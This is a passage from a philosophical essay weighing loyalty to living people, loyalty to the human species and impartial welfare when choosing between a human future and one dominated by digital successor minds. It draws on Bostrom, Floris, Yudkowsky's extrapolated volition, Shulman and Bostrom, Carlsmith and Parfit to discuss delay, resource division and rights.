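| Extra years of life have diminishing value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

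Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting it to full use. He does not present this as best all things considered, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

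Adding loyalty to the species changes these results. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's delay would cut it by one percentage point. The 2.5% of people who die during that year each lose an 80% chance of living 1,400 years, an average loss of 28 years across everyone now alive. The lower risk gains them only 14 years on average, so people now alive should not wait. But the delay is worth it to someone who values humanity's survival at more than 1,400 extra years of life for each living person, which is a strong preference but far from an infinite one.

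### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom notes that his x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40. On the simple model, it is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Someone loyal to the species would strongly prefer the first, because it leaves 240 million people alive. Most people would probably reject both. Loyalty to living people must therefore involve more than adding up their years, and Bostrom's later models allow for diminishing returns and for giving priority to the worst off.

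Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the online discussion, that a count of healthy years leaves out existing people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for family gives reasons both to wait and to hurry, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young would hurry for their parents' sake. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis. But his reply about family covers only relatives who are already alive. Attachment to unborn descendants gives no matching reason to hurry, so if living people's wishes count, loyalty to living people already includes some of the loyalty to the species that the model excludes.

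How much weight group preference gives to future people depends on how strongly people today care about them. One participant pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people care much more about living relatives than about the distant future. This is some evidence, but a person who wants one child or none may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any. Another participant observed that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that we might not be here if they had. Bostrom thinks governments, at least, act more as if they served their current citizens than all possible future people equally.

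The calculation also assumes that the worst result is death. A commenter, whose objection does not depend on loyalty to the species, feared that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 30% chance of 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the acceptable risk of extinction in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 37%.

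Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits readers who think the risk is small, but someone who starts from a risk of 50% would wait about 7 to 11 years under the assumptions in the table.

### Whether distant people are our equals now

Bostrom sets future people aside to isolate one consideration. Floris argues that they have rights against us now, though weaker ones than living people have. He works within deontology, the family of theories on which people can owe each other duties that do not depend on consequences. In his climate case, people today choose trivial benefits that would damage the climate for those who will live in two thousand years. Floris argues that they wrong those future people at the moment they choose, even if a generation in between repairs the climate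 and no harm occurs. He concludes that distant people already have moral status as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them to the dead, whose wishes can bind us although they no longer exist.

This also gives him an answer to the non-identity problem. Following the philosopher Rahul Kumar, he holds that we can owe something to whoever will be alive then, even if there is no fact yet about who they will be. The people who suffer from the ruined climate can complain that nobody took such claims into account, even though different people would have existed under another policy.

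Floris then argues that expected persons are not our equals at present. Being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, so he thinks actual personhood is more valuable and grounds stronger rights. The vital interests of people in the far future can still outweigh our trivial ones. But if the resources for limiting climate change could instead feed people starving today, and the interests on both sides were equally weighty, the living should come first. He thinks the far future can be a key moral priority, but not the most important one.

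His argument for the ranking is open to doubt. Suppose someone buries a bomb that will kill a child in 150 years. The child will then be as much a person as anyone alive today. If her standing now derives from the person she will be, that seems to be a reason to give her claim as much weight as a living person's, perhaps reduced for the chance that she never exists.

Even if Floris is right, his view does not favour Home. Successors would also be expected persons, with the same claims as our descendants, if they were persons and likely enough to exist. The rights he mentions, such as a right to a sustainable environment, protect people who come to exist but do not give anyone a right to be created. His ranking puts living people ahead of both descendants and successors, so it is closer to loyalty to the living than to loyalty to the species.

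### Choosing between the loyalties

One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper proposed a case that distinguishes loyalty to people now alive from loyalty to the species. Everyone becomes infertile, but nobody dies early and people live happily to the end. If someone thinks this would be bad only because the last generation would be lonely or short of carers, her loyalty is to people now alive. If she thinks it would be a catastrophe even with those problems solved, she cares about something beyond those people. To find out whether that is the species, she can imagine that equally numerous and happy nonhuman successors follow. An impartialist would think they made up for the missing humans, but someone loyal to the species would not.

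A person may have both loyalties, and how sharply they conflict depends partly on medicine. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be no worse for living people than waiting less than ten years at today's death rates. Most of them could expect to survive the delay, so they could protect the species without giving up much of their own chance at a longer life.

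## How a shared future could serve differing groups

A person loyal both to people now alive and to the species can weigh the two loyalties herself. But some people have only one of these loyalties, others care only about total welfare, and everyone has to share one future. Whoever shapes that future could give it a single impartial goal, or try to carry out what humanity would want after much more thought. They could also divide resources among groups, or give everyone rights and let each group live as it likes. A preference for one's own kind plays a different role in each arrangement.

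### A single impartial goal

If the only goal is to maximise welfare, a preference for humans matters only to the extent that satisfying it makes someone better off, and some theorists would ignore it even then. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain how badly humans might do under this goal. They use "super-beneficiary" to mean a being that can get far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

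Digital minds could benefit more than humans from the same resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel stronger pleasures, since engineers would not have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolution produced. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure.

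Shulman and Bostrom say that once such beings exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares this utilitarian to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI nicknamed Clippy that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms for anyone who aims only to maximise pleasure.

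*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's argument conflates how much each digital mind could gain with how many digital minds there could be. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals who gain more than a human would, but the first reason they give, rapid copying, only shows that digital minds could outnumber humans. Someone who refuses to add up benefits to separate people, as Taurek did, could reject the argument from numbers. She would still have to decide how to treat a single digital mind that gained far more from a resource than any human could.

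A single goal also has to be the right one. One of Barnett's commenters observed that even people who set out to create good experiences may disagree about which are best. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research group Forethought, points out that two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and what sort of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. So even people who reject group preference may compete over whose version of impartiality prevails.

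### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together, where those wishes agree. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. Someone who knows it is in box B does not really help Fred by handing him box A. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew better.

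Arbital, an online reference work, gives an example in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so an AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%, so a majority might not prevail under agreement in this sense. He also wants it to be easier to rule out a future than to steer people into one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake greatly, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

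These rules protect people who want humanity to continue. Replacing all humans with successors is a specific and irreversible step, so a determined minority might be able to block it. The same minority would have much less power to make other people raise human children instead of artificial ones.

Extrapolation could also remove the preference. Forethought asks readers to imagine buying their partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, they might no longer be able to justify giving their partner's interests special importance. Would they want to act on that conclusion today? Panickssery could ask the same about her preference for humans. Yudkowsky gives less weight to wishes that would be hard to explain to a person's present self, at least when they call for positive action, which would give her some protection from an extrapolated self she found alien.

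### Who gets consulted

Yudkowsky's procedure consults only humans who exist now. Arbital's reason for including all of them is that programmers who consulted only their friends would be "jerks" to everyone else. People who expect to disagree about the result may also find it easier to agree on the procedure beforehand.

Carlsmith thinks these reasons extend beyond humans. Suppose that many conscious AIs at least as intelligent as humans already share the world when the AI starts work. Excluding them because they are not human would be speciesist, and excluding them because their values differ from ours would justify excluding many humans too. If we could leave AIs out because humans who had thought long enough would treat them fairly, then, as Carlsmith observes about a similar point, the programmers could consult only themselves, since their own extrapolated wishes would also include fairness.

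The choice of whom to consult can decide the outcome. If 8 billion humans and 20 billion successors were consulted and each individual had an equal say, the successors would have 71% of the total say. If only humans had a say, the successors would depend entirely on human goodwill. Anyone designing a procedure to discover how much people should favour their own kind has to decide whom to consult before it begins.

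In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) start from the belief that humanity should keep and expand its power to choose its future. They tell readers who would rather hand the future over to superior machines that the paper is probably not for them. They want systems to follow the considered judgements people actually have, not those of idealised versions of themselves. In their view, a system that affects only some people should follow only those people's judgements, which would give communities a good deal of control over their own affairs.

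Konya and colleagues leave open how to combine everyone's judgements, and a bad method could be disastrous. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, one person picked at random becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty universe 0, then for everyone else failing to agree is worth

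0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99% would do better to give up all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Few people are that cruel, but using a random dictator as the starting point would give more bargaining power to any group that wanted outsiders to suffer. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use it.

Humans may also agree on little after long moral reflection. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking: two people who start in the same place are still close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. It also doubts that humans would converge on a detailed view that AIs and aliens did not share, because anything strong enough to bring all humans to that view would probably bring other minds to it too. If humans do agree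 on little, their extrapolated wishes might rule out some disasters but give no guidance on how to use most of the universe.

### Dividing the resources

Groups that can't agree on a goal may still be able to share resources. Suppose people who love home would be 99% satisfied with 1% of all resources, while impartial maximisers want as much as they can get. If the maximisers take the remaining 99%, both groups get about 99% of what they want. A winner-take-all fight would be better for a group only if it had more than a 99% chance of winning. They can't both have that chance, though both might think they do.

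The same division works in the original example if each share supports a number of beings proportional to its size. With 1% of the resources, 100 million descendants could live at a welfare level of 50, and the rest would support 19.8 billion successors at 60. The table gives the value of each future, in billions, on the impartial view and for two people who prefer Home for different reasons. One adds a fixed value of 1,000 billion if humanity survives, and the other multiplies her descendants' welfare by 3.

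| Future | Impartial total | Fixed value for survival | Descendants' welfare multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Successor | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Split, with 1% for humans | 1,193 | 2,193 | 1,203 |

The impartialist gives up less than 1%. The person who values survival likes the split far better than Home, since she cares about the successors' welfare too. But the person with a multiplier gains almost nothing from it, because she wants as many happy descendants as possible, and 1% of the resources supports only 1% as many. So whether a division can satisfy people who love home depends on whether they value survival or apply a multiplier.

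Shulman and Bostrom propose an even more lopsided division, giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as her first choice. They think ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as humans having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that a tiny share would far exceed what humans have now. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the division partly as a hedge, since either side could be wrong about morality.

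### Nearer and farther space

A commenter on Panickssery's essay suggested dividing the universe by distance. People with an ordinary idea of a good world, in which their friends and families flourish in biological bodies, would get everything within 1 billion light years. People with impartial and futuristic values would get everything from there out to 45 billion light years. If matter is spread evenly, the nearer region holds about one part in 91,000 of it. Another participant noted that people could never travel beyond about 10 billion light years, which raises the nearer region's share of the reachable matter to about one part in 1,000. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Toby Ord that roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the nearer region would hold about 20 million of them.

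That seems like plenty for people who mostly care about their families, and one participant wondered whether such people care about anything outside the solar system. Location helps because some people value nearby places for their own sake and others do not. Forethought gives a similar example, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the other galaxies.

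Another participant said the trade was unfair because people with ordinary values don't want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance of utopia. This is a good objection, because the proposal divides up space but everyone would share the danger of developing the technology to reach it. However, the impartial group could offer caution as part of the bargain. One participant estimated that delay loses roughly one galaxy a year, as distant galaxies move out of reach. At that rate, waiting a century would mean losing about 100 galaxies out of 20 billion. People who love home may value a safer century much more than another million galaxies.

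Someone else suspected that many moral outlooks lie between these two, and that people differ in the pace of change they are comfortable with. Regions could then change at a range of speeds, with those closer to home changing more slowly.

### Where division fails

Dividing the future between two groups gives neither much when both want as much as possible. Forethought thinks such groups can gain from trade mainly by finding something that serves them both. If one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they can create beings who are both blissful and wise. Similarly, descendants who became efficient digital minds might satisfy both an impartialist and someone who favors her own group, if she is willing to count them as part of it.

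Groups with very similar values may have the least to trade. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. Either could make a better trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Two peoples who each want to fill the galaxy with their own descendants are in the same position as Annie and Bob, because both want the same planets.

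People who love home might also become harder to satisfy as they grow richer. Forethought expects very rich people to spend most of their resources on things they always want more of, and warns that these need not be altruistic. Some people might collect galaxies or want larger monuments than their rivals. Forethought estimates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth could earn, and takes this as weak evidence that people would not give away a much larger share if they became far richer. Agreement may be easier to reach early, when a modest share still satisfies most of what people want.

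Once the groups reach an agreement, they have to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly and live on very little, so equal payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead gave money to whoever gained most from it, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Once digital minds outnumbered humans, they could also outvote them in every election.

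Some safeguards do not require favouritism towards humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many babies people made or require parents to pay for them. If a person could copy herself before an election, she might have to share one vote with her copies.

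A permanent reserve of property for humans is harder to defend this way. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider the principle that people may favour members of their own community, but AI advisers and colleagues might belong to that community more fully than human strangers on the other side of the world. They also compare humans to minorities with expensive needs, whom many people think it is right to protect.

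Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold an arrangement for sharing the future. Many people would object to engineering children's preferences like this. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the designers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, and that they could do so without causing it inner conflict. Even so, the approval of minds designed to approve is poor evidence that the arrangement treats them fairly. The evidence would be more reassuring if minds that weren't designed to approve of the arrangement also accepted it.

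### Rights and boundaries

Carlsmith does not think people need to share a goal, or even approve of one another's. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he imagines a human sect whose members are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, but spend most of their money on making paperclips. Most people in a liberal society would see this as no more of a problem than stamp collecting, because the members are using their own property.

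Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. Wanting to raise human descendants in one's own territory is not a meddling preference, but wanting there to be no artificial minds anywhere is. An impartial maximiser also has a meddling preference if she objects to her neighbours' human settlement because it is inefficient. Rights and boundaries would protect both the maximiser and the opponent of artificial minds in their own territories, and stop either from ruling the other.

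Carlsmith also separates the fear that AIs will kill people and take their property from the fear that AIs with different values will shape most of the future. People often combine the two. If the sect prospered by honest work until it could turn most of the reachable galaxies into paperclips, while everyone else kept enormous territories of their own, Carlsmith thinks the result would be a catastrophic waste. But he says it would be much more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, so it would not justify the same kind of resistance.

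People who want humanity to last would need an agreed share of resources as well as rights. Rights protect what a group already has, but nobody owns the distant galaxies yet. If they go to whoever arrives first, a group that expands slowly could end up with very little. Competition could also impoverish it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might multiply until wages fell to the cost of running a machine, which would be too little for humans to live on. Carlsmith accepts that a world could respect minimal rights and still lose all its love, joy and even consciousness.

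Rights can also make a division safer. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could forbid something a minority values highly even if they gained little from the ban. For example, a majority might ban unenhanced children or digital minds. Rights that no majority could remove would protect both.

### Preferences about what happens everywhere

Some preferences are hard to satisfy by giving people their own territory. A participant in the discussion of Panickssery's essay gave the example of Bob, who cannot accept the destruction of the Earth's ecosystems, and Bill, who cannot accept that animals in those ecosystems will suffer indefinitely. No payment would make either of them accept losing. Similarly, a second universe of vegans would not console someone who objects to factory farms in the first.

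Giving everyone more resources can make such conflicts worse. Suppose Bill's side gets 99% of the resources and uses them well, while the rest goes to wild ecosystems. If he thinks each unit of wilderness is 100 times as bad as his side's use of a unit is good, the result is worth 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01 to him, and doubling the resources would double his loss. He would prefer an empty universe, even though nobody has threatened him or broken an agreement.

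According to Arbital, humanity's extrapolated wishes would probably protect animals from people who harm them, because a small group would strongly object to the harm and few others would gain much from it. That is plausible for factory farming if people could get the same food another way, but less plausible for wilderness, since people like Bob also have strong feelings about it. Ecosystems in which animals behaved normally but did not suffer might please many people on both sides, though not those who want nature left as it is.

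The treatment of artificial minds raises similar problems. If most people are indifferent to such minds, Forethought thinks a concerned minority could cheaply buy them better conditions. But engineers might also design minds that enjoyed serving humans and never complained. Some people would regard this as slavery and others as kindness, and they would disagree just as much if it happened in another galaxy. Carlsmith holds that people may not abuse digital minds on their own property, just as they may not abuse children there. That rule is convincing, but applying it requires deciding which minds can suffer and what counts as abuse.

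People who agree that children matter still disagree about how to raise them. The participant who described Bob and Bill also imagined a strict religious community that considers it terrible for anyone to leave the faith. If the community controls its own region, nearly all its children will have to live by its rules, but if an outside authority makes every child attend lessons about other ways of life, the parents will constantly fear losing them. Panickssery's wish that people should be free to have unenhanced children could cause a similar dispute if others came to think that such children would suffer needlessly.

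In all these cases, the beings whose lives are at stake did not negotiate the division. Carlsmith says liberal societies usually justify crossing a boundary by pointing to a violation of someone else's boundary inside it, as when they rescue an abused child. This standard lets people dismiss some meddling preferences without dismissing all of them. But it won't help Bob and Bill until they agree on whether wild animals have claims of their own and whether anyone should protect them from nature.

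### When favouring one's own defeats itself

Even groups that care only about their own members can have reason to accept limits on favoring them. Derek Parfit's argument about parents who keep medicine for their own children also applies to whole groups. Suppose humans own cold regions of space that are ideal for computers, and digital minds own warm planets with oceans. Each group would gain 30 units from using its own territory and 50 from using the other's. The table lists the gains to humans first and to digital minds second.

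| | Digital minds keep their territory | Digital minds hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep their territory | 30, 30 | 80, 0 |
| Humans hand it over | 0, 80 | 50, 50 |

Humans gain 30 more by keeping their territory, whatever the digital minds do, and the same is true for the digital minds. If both groups do what is best for their own members, they end up with 30 each, when they could have had 50 each.

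The proof also works with other numbers. Let *k* be what a group gains from keeping its own territory and *g* what the other group would gain from it. Keeping its territory adds *k* to a group's total whatever the other group does, so two groups that favour their own members will both keep their territory and get *k* each. If both hand it over, they get *g* each. Whenever *g* is greater than *k*, and *k* is greater than zero, both groups do worse for their own members because both succeed in favouring them. Parfit calls a theory with this result directly collectively self-defeating.

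Two groups that cared equally about everyone would avoid the problem. Each would hand over territory, because doing so raises the total by 20 whatever the other group does. But this does not prove that impartiality is correct. Parfit thought the result counted against ordinary partial morality because a morality is supposed to be a code for everyone. He proposed revising that morality for such cases, so that people do what makes everyone's partial aims go better, provided enough others do the same. He did not think the result refuted self-interest as a theory of rational choice, since that theory is not a collective code. By the same reasoning, the argument is a stronger objection to the principle that everyone ought to favour their own kind than to Panickssery's personal preference. She would still want the exchange, because it would be better for humans.

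To get it, each group needs assurance that the other will hand over its territory too. They could exchange territories in a single transaction, or appoint someone to impose a penalty of more than 30 on a group that cheats. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. Without any of these, repeated dealings might be enough. Suppose the groups face the same choice again and again, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. A cheat gets 80 once and 30 in every later round, while honest groups get 50 each time. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation pays when

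50/(1 − *p*) ≥ 80 + 30*p*/(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least 0.6. A group that expects to become strong enough to take what it wants will put *p* much lower. Values may also drift until later generations no longer want what their ancestors bargained for.

Parfit's argument gives humans a reason to cooperate with successors once they exist, but not to create them by choosing Successor over Home. People now alive can't gain from exchanging territory with beings who do not exist.

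### What would settle the choice

Researchers could study some of the questions that bear on the choice among the four arrangements. They could ask people who want humanity to continue how much better a thousand human worlds would be than one. If most said "hardly at all", impartialists would give up very little in a division. If most wanted as many human worlds as possible, a division would offer both sides much less. Researchers could also have people from different cultures, and AIs with different training, think about the same moral questions separately for a long time. If the people converged, humanity's extrapolated wishes would be a more useful guide, and if the AIs reached the same conclusions, it would matter less whom the procedure consulted. Forethought thinks wide convergence is unlikely and the more realistic hope is that some people find the right values and trade with the rest.

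Tolerance and trade are most useful to groups that each have the power to help or harm the other. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may have comparable power for a while, and he would like agreements made in that period to give AIs a reason to cooperate. If one side will soon be able to ignore the other, an arrangement that depends on continued bargaining gives the weaker side little protection. The weaker side then needs the stronger one to care about rights for their own sake.

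People who agree about all of this could still disagree about the paperclip sect. Its members harm nobody, keep their promises, and are about to use most of the reachable universe for something almost everyone else considers worthless. Someone who would take the galaxies from them by force if she could is putting the best outcome ahead of rights, while someone who would let them go ahead accepts that a fair arrangement may produce a much worse future than an unfair one.
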